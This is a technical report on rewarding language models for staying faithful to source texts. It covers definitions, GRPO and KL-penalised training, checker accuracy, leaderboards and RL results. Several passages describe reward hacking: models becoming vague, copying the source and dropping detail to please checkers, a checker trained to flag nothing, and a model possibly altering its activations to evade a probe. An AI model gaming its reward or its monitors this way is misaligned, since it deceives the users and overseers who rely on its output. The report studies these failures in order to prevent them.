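# Rewarding Language Models for Faithfulness to Source Texts: Methods, Results and Limits

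## What does it mean for a model to be faithful to a source?

In research on language models, a model is faithful to a source text when it states only what the text supports. People use these models to summarise reports, answer questions about contracts and write up medical notes. For these tasks, the answer should rest only on the document, but models often add things it does not contain. One proposed remedy is a faithfulness reward. During training, a second program, the checker, labels each part of an answer as supported by the source or not, and the model's score rises with the share labelled as supported. How well this works depends partly on how one defines "faithful", which is easy to confuse with "true".

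Suppose a travel leaflet contains this sentence: "Edmund Hillary and Tenzing Norgay made the first ascent of Everest in May 1953, climbing from the Tibetan side." The leaflet has the route wrong, since the two men climbed from Nepal. Someone gives a model the leaflet and asks how the first ascent went. Here are four possible answers:

1. "Hillary and Tenzing reached the summit in May 1953." This is faithful and true.
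2. "They climbed from the Tibetan side." This is faithful but false, because the leaflet is wrong.
3. "John Hunt led their expedition." This is true, but Hunt appears nowhere in the leaflet, so nothing there supports it.
4. "They climbed without bottled oxygen." This is neither. The leaflet has nothing on oxygen, and the climbers did use it.

An answer is faithful if the source supports everything in it, whether or not the source is right. It is factual if it is true, whether or not a given source supports it. The answer about the Tibetan side is faithful but not factual, and the answer about Hunt is the reverse.

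Which property matters depends on the job. Someone who asks a trivia question wants the truth. But a summariser should report a controversial claim as written, and a program that extracts clinical notes should keep the symptoms a patient reported even if they clash with medical knowledge. Both examples come from Zahraei, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Unfaithfulness*, who also accept a summary that reports the claim and then adds a clearly separate disclaimer. (Read strictly, the disclaimer is itself an unsupported sentence. It seems a sensible exception, though, since the reader can tell which words come from the source.)

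Valjakka, Mylläri and colleagues (2026), in *The Labeling Problem in Hallucination Detection Benchmarks*, express the distinction as two tests. Both split an answer into claims, c, and use a reference text, R. An answer fails the faithfulness test if it contains a claim that R does not support (R ⊭ c). It fails the factual test only if it contains a claim that contradicts R (R ⊨ ¬c) or a specific, checkable statement that is false. A true addition that R neither supports nor contradicts, such as the sentence on Hunt, therefore fails only the faithfulness test. The factual test assumes that R is correct, which is reasonable for the answer key of a quiz but less so for the leaflet. A model that put the climbers in Nepal would be right, but it would fail both tests because it contradicted R.

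Confusing support with truth has practical consequences. Valjakka and a second annotator labelled 900 answers to open questions for factual errors, with both labelling 300 of them. The researchers then compared several automatic labellers with the human labels. For most combinations of judging model and answering model, asking the judge whether an answer was true, rather than whether it was supported, brought the automatic labels closer to the human ones and reduced the share of errors that were false alarms.

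Researchers use "hallucination" for both kinds of failure. *A multilingual hallucination benchmark* (2026) calls placing the Eiffel Tower in London a factuality hallucination, and adding unsupported claims to a summary a faithfulness hallucination. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey, makes the same distinction. *The FACTS Leaderboard* (Cheng, Jacovi and colleagues, 2025) instead uses "factuality" in both cases, and separates factuality with respect to a given context from factuality with respect to world knowledge. Here, "faithful" means factual with respect to a given context.

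Researchers also use "faithful" in an unrelated sense, to describe the reasoning that many models write out before they answer. That reasoning is faithful if it reflects how the model actually reached the answer. A model could summarise the leaflet perfectly even if its written reasoning had nothing to do with how it produced the summary. Its reasoning could also accurately show that it ignored the leaflet. The rest of this report concerns the match between an answer and its source.

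### Training before any faithfulness reward

A model normally goes through three kinds of training before anyone adds a reward for support.

In pre-training, the first stage, the model predicts the next token (a word or piece of a word) across an enormous body of text. After each prediction, its parameters are adjusted to make the token that actually came next more probable. *Train for Truth, Keep the Skills* (Chen, Asai and colleagues, 2025) points out that this optimises likelihood without enforcing factual correctness. It also does not require the model's output to be supported by a source. If a news summary in the training text includes a detail the journalist knew from elsewhere, the model learns to predict that detail too.

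In the next stage, supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. It is still trained to predict the next token, but on better text. Suppose the example answer is "They reached the top in May 1953". A model that favours "1956" over "1953" incurs the same loss as one that favours "summit" over "top" equally strongly, though only the wrong year is unfaithful. Faithful examples do help, but they do so by teaching the model to write similar answers. Chen and colleagues also cite earlier findings that fine-tuning can make a model hallucinate more when the examples contain facts it did not learn in pre-training.

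Preference training comes next. People, or models standing in for them, compare two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one, and the model learns to produce answers like those they prefer. A careful rater will mark down an unsupported detail, but a hurried one may prefer it because it makes the answer look fuller. Raters also weigh safety and tone, which can conflict with faithfulness to the source. Zahraei and colleagues followed models from two open families through their training stages and compared how faithfully they summarised claims that matched their existing knowledge and claims that contradicted it. Preference training widened the gap in faithfulness between the two kinds of claims more than any other stage did.

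A model may become more faithful during the three stages, but only as a by-product, because none of them scores its output for support in the source.

### Paying for support directly

Reinforcement learning (RL) trains a model using a score for the property developers want, so nobody has to write ideal answers. The model generates an answer, a program scores it, and training adjusts the model's parameters to make high-scoring answers more probable. A faithfulness reward could be the share of an answer's sentences that the checker labels as supported by the source.

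A popular RL algorithm for this is GRPO, short for group relative policy optimization. It samples a group of answers to each prompt and scores each answer against the others:

advantage = (reward − group mean) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes answers with a positive advantage more probable and answers with a negative advantage less probable. Suppose a model writes four ten-sentence summaries of an article, and the checker finds 9, 7, 7 and 5 of the sentences supported. The rewards are 0.9, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. Subtracting their mean, 0.7, and dividing by their standard deviation, about 0.14, gives advantages of +1.41, 0, 0 and −1.41. Training then makes the best summary more probable and the worst less probable, and the two in the middle have no effect.

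Dividing by the spread means that a trivial difference in reward, or a small mistake by the checker, can count for as much as a large, real difference. For example, rewards of 0.72, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.68 would produce exactly the same advantages. If all four summaries score the same, the model learns nothing from the group.

Developers usually add a KL penalty, a cost for drifting away from the model as it was before RL. (KL stands for Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much one probability distribution differs from another.) Training then maximises the average of

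r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

where r(x, y) is the reward for answer y to prompt x, π is the model in training, π_ref is a frozen copy of the starting model, and β sets the price of drift. Chen and colleagues set β to 0.001 for the larger of their two models. In the simplest estimate of the divergence, an answer that has become ten times more probable than it was contributes ln 10, about 2.3, and so costs 0.0023 of reward. That is tiny beside a reward that runs from 0 to 1, and it leaves a model plenty of room to change its habits. Chen and colleagues also stopped training whenever a checkpoint lost more than 10% on any test of general ability, so they evidently did not rely on the penalty alone.

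Direct preference optimization (DPO) avoids the sampling loop by training on pairs of answers, one marked as better. It raises the probability of the better answer relative to the worse one, again measured against the starting model. Developers often use DPO for general preference training, but it can also train for factual accuracy or faithfulness if a checker picks the better answer in each pair. To compare DPO with their RL method, Chen and colleagues sampled eight answers per prompt, computed the share of correct claims in each, and paired the two answers with the largest gap, provided their lengths differed by less than 10%. Without the length condition, the model might have learned to change the length of its answers instead of their accuracy. The pairs are usually collected before training, so DPO cannot respond to habits the model develops during training, as RL can by scoring new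 answers throughout.

RL cannot by itself distinguish a good answer from one that merely scores well. Reward hacking means raising the reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Cheng and colleagues give an example from testing. A user asks for the main reasons a company's revenue fell in the third quarter and gets the answer, "The company faced challenges in Q3 that impacted its revenue." The financial report fully supports this statement, but the answer gives none of the reasons the user asked for.

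Suppose a one-sentence answer like this replaced the summary with five supported sentences in the group above. Its only sentence is supported, so its reward would be 1.0 and its advantage about +1.35, the highest in the group. The advantage of the summary with nine supported sentences would drop from +1.41 to +0.58, and both summaries with seven would have negative advantages. GRPO would be working as designed, but it would train the model to be vague.

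### Which source?

Rewarding a model for supported answers requires a text to compare them with, and that text can relate to the model in three different ways.

The source may be a document in the prompt, like the leaflet. This includes retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search step finds passages and adds them to the prompt before the model answers. Here the model already has the evidence and can improve by using it more carefully.

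Sometimes only the grader sees the documents. For each training prompt, Chen and colleagues ran a web search and stored up to ten pages. The model being trained answered without seeing them. A separate model then checked the answer against the most relevant passages and gave a reward of 1 if it found no contradictions and 0 otherwise. The model being trained has only its stored knowledge to draw on, but it can learn which claims to make and which to leave out. This reward is also less strict than a test of support, because it does not penalize claims that the stored pages neither confirm nor contradict.

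The source can also be the model's training corpus. Chen and colleagues define the hallucinations they target as output that the training data cannot verify, and they use web pages to check for them. The model cannot reread the corpus, which is far too large to put in a prompt, so a reward of this kind needs a way to find the relevant part.

### How faithful current models are

Two public leaderboards track faithfulness to a document in the prompt. Google DeepMind (2024) introduced one of them, FACTS Grounding, with 1,719 examples. Each example pairs a document of up to 32,000 tokens with a request and an instruction to answer only from the document. In the second version of FACTS Grounding, which Cheng and colleagues describe, two judge models (Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-5) mark each answer as grounded or not, and a single unsupported claim makes it fail. The judges also fail answers that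 avoid answering the request, which is meant to catch the vagueness described above.

Cheng and colleagues published these scores in December 2025, along with scores on a separate test of factual questions that models had to answer from stored knowledge:

| Model | Grounding (%) | Stored knowledge (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 74.2 | 63.2 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 69.9 | 30.7 |
| GPT-5 | 69.6 | 55.8 |
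| Gemini 3 Pro | 69.0 | 76.4 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | 62.1 | 30.6 |
| GPT-5.1 | 50.0 | 43.2 |
| o3 | 36.2 | 57.1 |

The test results reflect the difference between being factual and being faithful, since a model's score in one column does not predict its score in the other well. Gemini 3 Pro scored far higher than Gemini 2.5 Flash on stored knowledge but no higher on grounding in a document. o3 beat GPT-5 on stored knowledge but scored about half as much on grounding.

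An answer passes only if every claim in it is supported, so a model can score near 70% even when almost all of its claims are supported. If each claim in a 20-claim answer had a 98% chance of being supported, independently of the others, the whole answer would pass only about two times in three. The judges are also imperfect. They matched human raters on 76% and 72% of 320 test answers, so a gap of a few points between models means little. By late March 2026 the leading score had risen slowly to 76.17%, achieved by GPT-5.2, according to The Aggregate Digest's *AI Benchmark Digest* (2026).

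The other leaderboard comes from Vectara, a company that sells tools for detecting and correcting hallucinations. Models summarise more than 7,700 articles using only the text provided, and Vectara's detector, HHEM, gives each summary a score between 0 and 1. Summaries scoring below 0.5 count as hallucinated, and the headline figure is the share of a model's summaries that are hallucinated. This figure excludes refusals, so a model could improve its rate by declining the hard articles. Vectara therefore also reports how often each model answers.

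When the current version launched in late 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, a small and cheap model, had the lowest hallucination rate at 3.3%. Gemini 3 Pro had 13.6%, and GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4 were all above 10%. These figures depend on a single detector, and Vectara's own paper, *Benchmarking LLM Faithfulness in RAG with Evolving Leaderboards*, cites the limitations of existing detection methods as the reason for building a different judge. Still, on both leaderboards, more capable models are often less faithful.

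Most of these models now have successors, so their scores are a poor guide to the best models of late 2026. More recent tests suggest that the problem remains. In *Rethinking Faithfulness in LLMs*, Zhang, Peng and colleagues (October 2026) reported that most of 39 open-weight models leaned towards answering even when the document did not contain the answer. The same month, Zahraei and colleagues found that every model they tested, including Claude Sonnet 4.6, summarised a document less faithfully when its main claim conflicted with what the model had learned.

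## How can a machine check that a text is supported by its source?

A checker can label a sentence or claim as supported or unsupported, or give a probability that the source supports it. *FaithLens* (Si, Wang and colleagues, 2025) defines a claim as supported if an ordinary reader would agree that it is true according to the document. A good checker should therefore accept a sentence that repeats the Everest leaflet's mistake about the Tibetan side and reject the true but unsupported sentence about John Hunt.

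### Five kinds of checker

One approach uses textual entailment, the task of deciding whether one text follows from another. An entailment classifier reads the source as the premise and the answer, or one sentence of it, as the hypothesis. It outputs the probabilities that the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. A checker treats the last two as unsupported. These classifiers usually learn from short, simple pairs, so they tend to fail when a claim combines facts from different parts of a long document. *MiniCheck* (2024) introduced LLM-AggreFact, a collection of datasets in which people labelled claims as supported by a document or not. An entailment model with 11 billion parameters scored 61% on it, where guessing scores 50%.

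A question-answering check tests an answer one detail at a time. Q², which Or Honovich and colleagues published in 2021, picks out phrases in the answer, such as "the Tibetan side", and generates a question for each ("From which side did they climb?"). Another model answers the question from the source alone, and the phrase passes if it matches that model's reply. This shows which detail is wrong, but a mistake in writing the question, answering it or comparing the reply with the phrase can make the result wrong. Details that no question covers go unchecked. QAFactEval, a later system of this kind, scored 66.5% in the same tests.

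FActScore and VeriScore use a language model to split an answer into short claims that each state one fact. A search step then finds passages for each claim, and a model labels the claim according to whether the passages support it. *MiniCheck* gives an example of an error that a checker can easily miss if it reads a whole sentence at once. A summary of an interview about airline delays states that airlines consider weather and labour problems beyond their control, but that experts disagree. The expert in the interview disagreed only about labour, so the summary is wrong about the weather.

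However, a claim can lose its context when it stands alone. For *Verifying the Verifiers*, Seo, Han and colleagues (2025) collected examples from 14 benchmarks and discarded about 42% of them because a language model judged the statement too unclear to verify by itself. One discarded statement was "This is not considered overpopulation." Splitting also may not improve accuracy much. When Si and colleagues split the claims in their tests into single facts, none of ten checkers' scores changed by more than half a point. Splitting still helps to find the error within a sentence.

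Small dedicated checkers take the same input as entailment classifiers but train on examples closer to the task. AlignScore, with 355 million parameters, was trained on 4.7 million examples. The first MiniCheck models used at most 35,000, including 14,000 that their developers constructed to be difficult. In one construction method, GPT-4 wrote two sentences for each fact in a claim, which supported the fact only when combined. It then wrote a document containing all of these sentences. Leaving one sentence out produced a similar document that no longer supported the claim. A model trained on such pairs has to check for every fact. Small checkers still struggle with multi-step reasoning and unfamiliar subjects. In *ThinknCheck* (2026), a 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck scored 50.0% on scientific claims, no better than guessing.

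Finally, a large general-purpose model can act as the judge. It is given the source, the claim and instructions, and it writes a verdict, often with reasons. Large judges reason better across passages, but their verdicts depend on the prompt. Seo and colleagues found that adding nine worked examples improved 11 of 12 models. Valjakka and colleagues compared asking judges whether a claim is supported with asking whether it is true. They found that a judge's capability alone did not determine how much the wrong question biased its labels.

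### Turning labels into a reward

Pham, Vu and colleagues (2026), in *Copying Is Not Grounding*, write the basic faithfulness reward, the share of supported sentences, as

R(y) = (1/n) · Σ 1[g(yₛ, P) ≥ κ]

where y is an answer of n sentences, P is the source passages, g(yₛ, P) is the checker's probability that the passages support sentence s, and κ is the threshold. The term 1[…] equals 1 if the sentence reaches the threshold and 0 otherwise.

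Suppose a model writes four sentences about the leaflet, and κ is 0.5. The probabilities here are invented:

| Sentence | Support probability | Credit |
|---|---|---|
| Hillary and Tenzing were the first to climb Everest. | 0.98 | 1 |
| They climbed from the Tibetan side. | 0.97 | 1 |
| They reached the top in spring. | 0.46 | 0 |
| John Hunt led their expedition. | 0.03 | 0 |

The reward is (1 + 1 + 0 + 0) ÷ 4 = 0.5. The checker wrongly gives the sentence about spring a 0, since the leaflet gives the month as May. If the model writes "They reached the top in May 1953" and the probability rises to 0.98, the reward becomes 0.75, though the answer is no more faithful. The model could also score 1.0 by deleting the last two sentences.

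The threshold also gives a sentence scoring 0.51 the same reward as one scoring 0.99, so the model has no incentive to make a barely acceptable sentence clearer. Scoring claims instead of sentences allows partial credit. The summary of the airline interview would get three quarters of a point if three of its four claims were supported.

### How accurate are checkers?

The usual score on LLM-AggreFact is balanced accuracy, which averages the share of supported claims that the checker accepts and the share of unsupported claims that it rejects. A checker that accepts every claim therefore scores 50%. GPT-4 scored 75.3% in 2024. The 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck later reached 77.4%, and *ThinknCheck* reported 78.1% for a model with only 1 billion parameters that writes out its reasoning first. Without the reasoning, that model scored 57.5%. In November 2026, *GauntletScore* reported 79.5%, level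 with the best published checkers. This is about four points higher than GPT-4's score two and a half years earlier, though the benchmark gained a dataset in the meantime.

Some of the remaining error is in the human labels. Seo and colleagues had four language models check 1,749 examples and looked for cases where a model disagreed with the label and gave sound reasons. People then re-examined 344 of these cases and found 117 wrong labels and 159 ambiguous examples. In one ambiguous example, the answer depended on knowing that "Red Devils" is a nickname for Manchester United. After the mislabeled and ambiguous examples were corrected or removed, MiniCheck fell from second to fifth among nine checkers. The review would have missed any mistake that the annotators and all four models shared, so the cleaned labels probably still contain some errors.

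Si and colleagues used the cleaned examples to test their own checker, FaithLens, which has 8 billion parameters and explains its verdicts. In training, it earned a reward for an explanation if the explanation led a weaker model to the correct label. They report macro-F1, which combines missed errors and false alarms for each label and then averages the two labels. The table gives the average over 12 datasets and the scores on four of them:

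| Checker | Average | News summaries (CNN) | Expert questions (ExpertQA) | Multi-step claims (HoVer) | Reasoning steps (REVEAL) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FaithLens | 86.4 | 84.9 | 79.6 | 82.9 | 92.2 |
| GPT-5.2 | 86.1 | 87.9 | 82.6 | 82.9 | 93.3 |
| o3 | 82.1 | 67.8 | 79.6 | 81.1 | 92.2 |
| MiniCheck (7B) | 80.7 | 70.0 | 72.9 | 74.9 | 91.0 |
| AlignScore | 75.6 | 45.7 | 75.0 | 73.3 | 92.2 |

A small checker can evidently match a large judge on average, though the strongest models of late 2026 may do better than GPT-5.2. Older checkers do badly on the CNN summaries, where they must judge a summary of about three sentences as one claim. MiniCheck trails the larger models on HoVer, where checking a claim requires combining several facts.

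ExpertQA, which contains answers to specialists' questions, looks even harder when the original labels are used. *GauntletScore* reports only 60.0% there, compared with 90.6% on REVEAL. Problems with the labels may explain part of this gap. In Seo and colleagues' sample of 100 ExpertQA claims, the original annotators had marked 50 as unsupported. After the review, only 29 remained in that category, and 14 were ambiguous.

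Finding the exact unsupported words is much harder than labelling a sentence. Su, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Hallucination Span Detection*, compared the text that models flagged with the text that people had marked as unsupported. GPT-5 had an F1 score of 42.2 (100 is a perfect match), o3 had 51.2, and a 14-billion-parameter model trained for the task had 58.3. GPT-5 found 71% of the unsupported text, but only 30% of what it flagged was unsupported. A reward that penalized individual flagged words would therefore penalize a lot of supported text.

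### Why a good measure can be a weak target

A checker that makes mistakes can still be useful for comparing models, provided the mistakes affect them about equally. Godbole and Jia (2025), in *Verify with Caution*, tested five checkers on answers from several systems. When human labels showed that one system was significantly better than another, no checker put the worse one significantly ahead, though the checkers sometimes missed real differences or found differences that were not there.

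A checker that estimates a model's faithfulness well can still fail as a training reward. Suppose a model writes 100 sentences, of which 90 are supported, and the checker accepts all 90 as well as 2 of the 10 unsupported ones. It reports 92%, which is a decent estimate. But RL on the checker's scores discourages the kinds of sentence it rejected and leaves alone, or even encourages, the two unsupported kinds it accepted. If the model ends up writing 10 unsupported sentences per 100, all of those two kinds, the checker will report 100% even though the model is no more faithful than before. The same checker caught 80% of unsupported sentences before training and catches none afterwards, so its accuracy on a benchmark of the earlier kinds of sentence no longer applies.

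The checkers' errors follow a pattern that a model trained on their scores can learn. Godbole and Jia grouped claims by how many two-word sequences they shared with the source. For summaries and long answers, checkers caught only about half of the unsupported claims in the group with the most overlap, so they often missed a small change to a copied sentence. They also tended to reject supported claims that used very different words from the source. Both errors reward the model for staying close to the source's wording.

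Long sources add another bias. Some checkers can read only a few hundred words at a time, so they split the document and accept a claim if any piece supports it. A sentence that correctly connects the first page with the last may then look unsupported. When Godbole and Jia made a long-context checker work this way, it switched from "supported" to "unsupported" on more than 10% of the affected claims in 8 of 11 datasets. Training a model against such a checker could discourage it from connecting distant passages.

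Similarly accurate checkers can also train a model to behave differently. GPT-4-turbo and the 7-billion-parameter MiniCheck had average scores within about a point of each other, but on 5 of 14 datasets, they both flagged fewer than half of the claims that at least one of them flagged.

A model can also raise its reward by exploiting flaws in how the reward uses the checker's verdicts. When Pham and colleagues trained a model on the basic reward, the reward rose from 87.1% to 98.9%, but the share of expected answers included in the model's text fell from 45.5% to 27.6%, largely because the model copied more and wrote less. Checkers can learn shortcuts too. Su and colleagues used GRPO to train a checker to mark unsupported words, and it increasingly marked nothing. An empty list earned the full reward whenever the text had no errors, whereas marking a real error in slightly the wrong place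 reduced the reward. To counter this, Su and colleagues halved the advantages on error-free texts after GRPO had computed them. Reducing the reward for correct empty lists would not have helped, because GRPO divides by the spread of rewards, which would cancel the change.

One precaution is to evaluate the trained model with a checker not used in its training. Pham and colleagues took their main judge from a different model family. A held-out checker can still share the training checker's biases, such as a preference for copied words, so human labels on the trained model's answers are better evidence.

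### What checking costs

RL needs many checks. A training run that samples eight answers to each of 4,000 prompts and checks ten sentences per answer needs 320,000 checks. Si and colleagues report that 1,200 checks cost $15.30 with GPT-5.2 and about $0.10 with FaithLens. At those rates, the run would cost roughly $4,080 with GPT-5.2 and $27 with FaithLens.

The cost gap was already large in 2024, when checking the 13,000 claims in LLM-AggreFact's test set cost $107 with GPT-4 and $0.24 with a small MiniCheck model. Splitting the claims into single facts raised the cost with GPT-4 to $212. According to LLM-AggreFact's *A Leaderboard for Grounded Factuality*, checking a response with GPT-4 can easily cost more than ten times as much as producing it.

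Searching for evidence increases the number of checks. *MiniCheck* notes that the short biographies used to test FActScore, each 110 to 150 words long, contain 26 to 41 facts. Checking each fact against five documents takes 130 to 205 checks per biography.

Slow scoring can be as much of an obstacle as expensive scoring, because the model cannot learn from an answer until it has been scored. VeriScore originally took about two minutes per response. Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, reduced this to under five seconds. The original program worked mostly in sequence, extracting claims one sentence at a time, while their version sends all the sentences to a group of language-model servers at once, runs the web searches in parallel, and then verifies all the claims together. This made it practical to score answers during RL. Earlier work had avoided the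 need to do so by scoring answers in advance for DPO. The amount of computation probably fell much less than the time, because the servers still have to extract and verify every claim.

### Signals from inside the model

Some methods avoid calling an outside checker during training, and take the signal from a model's own probabilities or internal state.

Chuang, Cohen-Wang and colleagues (2025), in *SelfCite*, use probabilities to train a model to cite its source. The model writes a statement r and cites a set of sentences E from the document C. The method then measures how probable the model finds the same statement under two changes to the document. If the citation is necessary, removing the cited sentences should make the statement less probable. If it is sufficient, the cited sentences alone should keep the statement probable. In logarithms:

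drop = log p(r | C) − log p(r | C without E)

hold = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C)

Adding the two cancels the term for the full document:

reward = log p(r | E) − log p(r | C without E)

Suppose the statement "They climbed from the Tibetan side" has a probability of 0.25 given only the cited sentence and 0.01 with that sentence removed. The reward is ln(0.25/0.01), about 3.2. If the citation points to an irrelevant sentence, removing that sentence barely changes the statement's probability and keeping only that sentence doesn't raise it, so the reward is low or negative.

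Chuang and colleagues sampled ten citations for each statement, kept the one with the highest reward, and trained the model to prefer these citations over its original ones. On a benchmark of long documents, with GPT-4o judging the citations, F1 rose from 73.8 to 77.9. It reached 79.1 when the trained model also sampled several citations and kept the best. But the reward favoured longer citations, and the model learned to cite too much unless the researchers padded the shorter citations in its training pairs. On one dataset, citation precision was 82.3 with this padding and 62.9 without it.

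The reward improves citations but not necessarily answers, because it compares different citations for a statement the model has already written. An unsupported statement can therefore remain. Chuang and colleagues found almost no change in the correctness of their main model's answers. Stored knowledge also weakens the signal. If a model has already learned the year of the first ascent, it may assign "1953" a high probability with or without the leaflet, so even a correct citation would receive little reward.

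In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Pro with web search to label claims in answers by Gemma-3-12B, a smaller model. They then trained probes, which are small classifiers, to predict those labels from Gemma's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text. During RL, a probe flagged claims that were probably false, and the model kept, retracted or corrected each one. Other probes scored the retractions and corrections. The reward was that score multiplied by ratings for being readable and on topic.

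The probes cost about $3,818 to run over the first 300 training steps, compared with an estimated $344,064 for Gemini with search. *Features as Rewards*, a companion post from the researchers' company, Goodfire, suggests why a model might have this information without using it. For example, the model may fail to detect whether a task calls for facts, since people also ask it for fiction.

A model trained against a probe might learn to change its activations so that the probe misses its false claims. Prasad and colleagues therefore ran the reward probes on a frozen copy of the original model as it processed the trained model's text. The trained model could then raise its reward only by changing its words. In principle, it could still learn to produce false claims that the probes missed, but after training the probes were about as good at picking successful corrections as before.

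The probes performed worse in use than in validation. On prepared test examples, the probe that classified claims ranked a false claim above a true one 94% of the time. With the whole system running, it caught only 56% to 61% of false claims, though 85% to 88% of the claims it flagged were false. The full system reduced false claims by 58%, but this required using probes to monitor the answer and choose the best of 32 corrections. The trained model by itself made 10% fewer false claims.

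These probes also test whether a claim is true, because their labels came from the web. They might flag "They climbed from the Tibetan side" as false even in a faithful summary of the leaflet. A probe for faithfulness would need labels for whether the document in the prompt supports each claim. Prasad and colleagues did not try this.

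## Does rewarding support make models more faithful?

Any reward built on an automatic checker inherits the checker's mistakes. The first systems that rewarded support avoided this by paying people to judge the answers.

*WebGPT* (2021) introduced a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that browses the web before answering and must collect references as it browses. Raters looked for answers that were relevant, coherent and supported by trustworthy references, as He (2021) reported for the news site Synced. The largest model wrote 64 answers to each question, and a reward model trained to predict the raters' preferences picked one. Raters preferred the selected answers to those of human demonstrators 56% of the time, and to answers taken from Reddit 69% of the time. Because the raters chose the better answer overall, these percentages don't measure how much of the advantage came from better support.

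DeepMind's GopherCite, presented in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022), had to put its evidence in a special format so that a program could confirm that each quote appeared word for word in the source. People then judged whether the quote supported the answer, and a reward model learned to predict their ratings. Answers improved substantially, both when the reward model chose among several candidates and when it supplied the score for RL. The system could also decline to answer when its confidence was low.

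*ATTRICITE* (2026) uses a more recent citation reward that needs no raters. It trains Qwen3-4B, a small open model, to find the paper that a scientific author cited in a given passage. The model can take up to five actions, such as searching or opening a paper, and then picks one paper. It earns 1 if the choice matches the author's and 0 otherwise. The search results leave out the paper containing the passage, since its bibliography would reveal the answer. The reward is easy to compute, but the author's choice is only a proxy for support. The model earns nothing for choosing another paper that supports the passage equally well, and authors sometimes cite papers that don't support their claims.

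Like the SelfCite reward described earlier, this one scores the citation and not what the answer states.

### Summaries that follow from the article

Roit, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *Factually Consistent Summarization via Reinforcement Learning with Textual Entailment Feedback*, used an entailment classifier as the reward. They started from T5 models that had already learned to summarise by imitation, and gave each token of a new summary the reward

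r = (1 − α) · r_NLI + α · r_KL

The entailment term, r_NLI, is zero for every token except the last, where it equals the logarithm of the classifier's probability that the article entails the whole summary. The second term, r_KL, is log(π_SL ÷ π_RL), where π_SL is the token's probability under the original supervised model and π_RL is its probability under the model in training. This term is negative for tokens that training has made more probable, so it acts as the KL penalty. The weight α sets the balance between the two terms.

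Suppose the model could replace a summary that has an entailment probability of 0.5 with one at 0.9. With α at 0.1, the entailment term rises by 0.9 × ln(0.9/0.5), or 0.53. If the better summary has to become ten times as probable as it was under the original model, the KL penalty is 0.1 × ln 10, or 0.23, so the change raises the total reward. With α at 0.2, the gain is 0.47 and the penalty is 0.46, so the total reward barely rises. Unlike a reward with a threshold, the logarithm also rewards improvement in summaries that would already pass.

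The main test used XSum, a collection of about 200,000 BBC articles. Its creators took the opening sentence of each article as the summary and the rest as the source. Journalists don't always repeat details from the opening sentence later in the article, so many of these summaries contain facts that the source lacks. Earlier work had found that only 20% of the summaries were entailed by their sources. A model that imitates them well therefore learns to add unsupported details.

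Roit and colleagues also tried two baselines that used the same classifier without RL. In the first, they deleted every training example whose summary the classifier rejected, which left 60% of the data. In the second, they kept all the data but put a phrase before each article stating whether its summary was entailed, then always requested an entailed summary at test time. The table shows results for the 11-billion-parameter T5-XXL. ROUGE-1 measures word overlap with the original BBC sentence.

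| Training | Entailed, by classifier (%) | Supported, by human raters (%) | ROUGE-1 | Summary words found in article (%) | Length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 63.9 | 27.3 | 45.3 | 68.9 | 21.7 |
| Imitation, filtered data | 74.5 | 31.3 | 43.8 | 69.2 | 20.7 |
| Imitation, labelled data | 71.6 | not rated | 45.2 | 69.8 | 20.9 |
| RL, α = 0.2 | 83.2 | 39.0 | 44.8 | 72.1 | 20.1 |
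| RL, α = 0.1 | 94.7 | 56.6 | 41.8 | 75.0 | 17.7 |

(The two RL runs also differed in how randomly the model sampled its summaries, so α may not explain the whole difference between them.)

RL used the classifier far more effectively than either baseline did. The human ratings matter most, because the model trained on the classifier's scores. With α at 0.1, the share of summaries that people found supported rose by 29 points, almost as much as the classifier's 31. The score from Q², the question-answering checker described earlier, also rose, from 41.1 to 54.8, though Q² wasn't used in training. So the model became more faithful rather than just learning to fool the classifier. The ratings cover only 100 articles, with three raters each, but the share people found supported doubled, a rise well outside the reported margins of five or six points.

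Still, the gap between 94.7% and 56.6% is large. Some of it arose because the raters were told to reject a summary for any slight deviation. The rest came from errors that the classifier missed. By majority vote, the raters rejected 39 of the 100 summaries, 28 of those for a small addition such as a name, a number or a job title. One article mentioned Kevin O'Malley without giving his job, and the summary called him the Irish Ambassador. The classifier accepted most of these additions, and Roit and colleagues suspect that it relied on its own stored knowledge.

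Part of the improvement came from the model giving less detail. Roit and colleagues examined 60 cases in which the classifier changed its verdict on a summary during training, nearly always from rejecting to accepting it. In 27 of them, the model had dropped a detail, such as the grounds for an arrest. In 13, it had moved to broader wording, for example saying that astronauts had "returned to Earth" instead of "landed in Florida". Raters did not seem to miss the details. With α at 0.1, the share of summaries they found to capture the main point rose from 61.6% to 78.0%, and the share they found concise rose from 35.0% to 61.0%. Leaving out details makes sense in a one-sentence summary, but it may not in a long answer to someone who wants them.

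The drop in ROUGE is less worrying than it looks. Raters found only 23.6% of the original BBC sentences supported, so a more faithful model ought to depart from them. The trained model also used more of the article's words, though mostly without lifting long passages. (Longer answers leave much more scope for copying as a shortcut.)

XSum also left unusually large room for improvement. When Roit and colleagues trained on summaries of Reddit posts, the classifier already accepted 94.1% of the supervised model's output. RL raised this to 99.4%, but the Q² score rose by only three points. A model trained on human preferences between summaries of the same posts had 94.6% of its output accepted, so a general reward for entailment improved faithfulness more than a reward built from ratings of that task. Model size also mattered. On XSum, a T5 with 220 million parameters raised its reward by writing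 summaries half as long as the originals.

### Current language models and many tasks

T5 had a single task, but people use newer language models for many, and a model trained to summarise faithfully may not answer questions faithfully.

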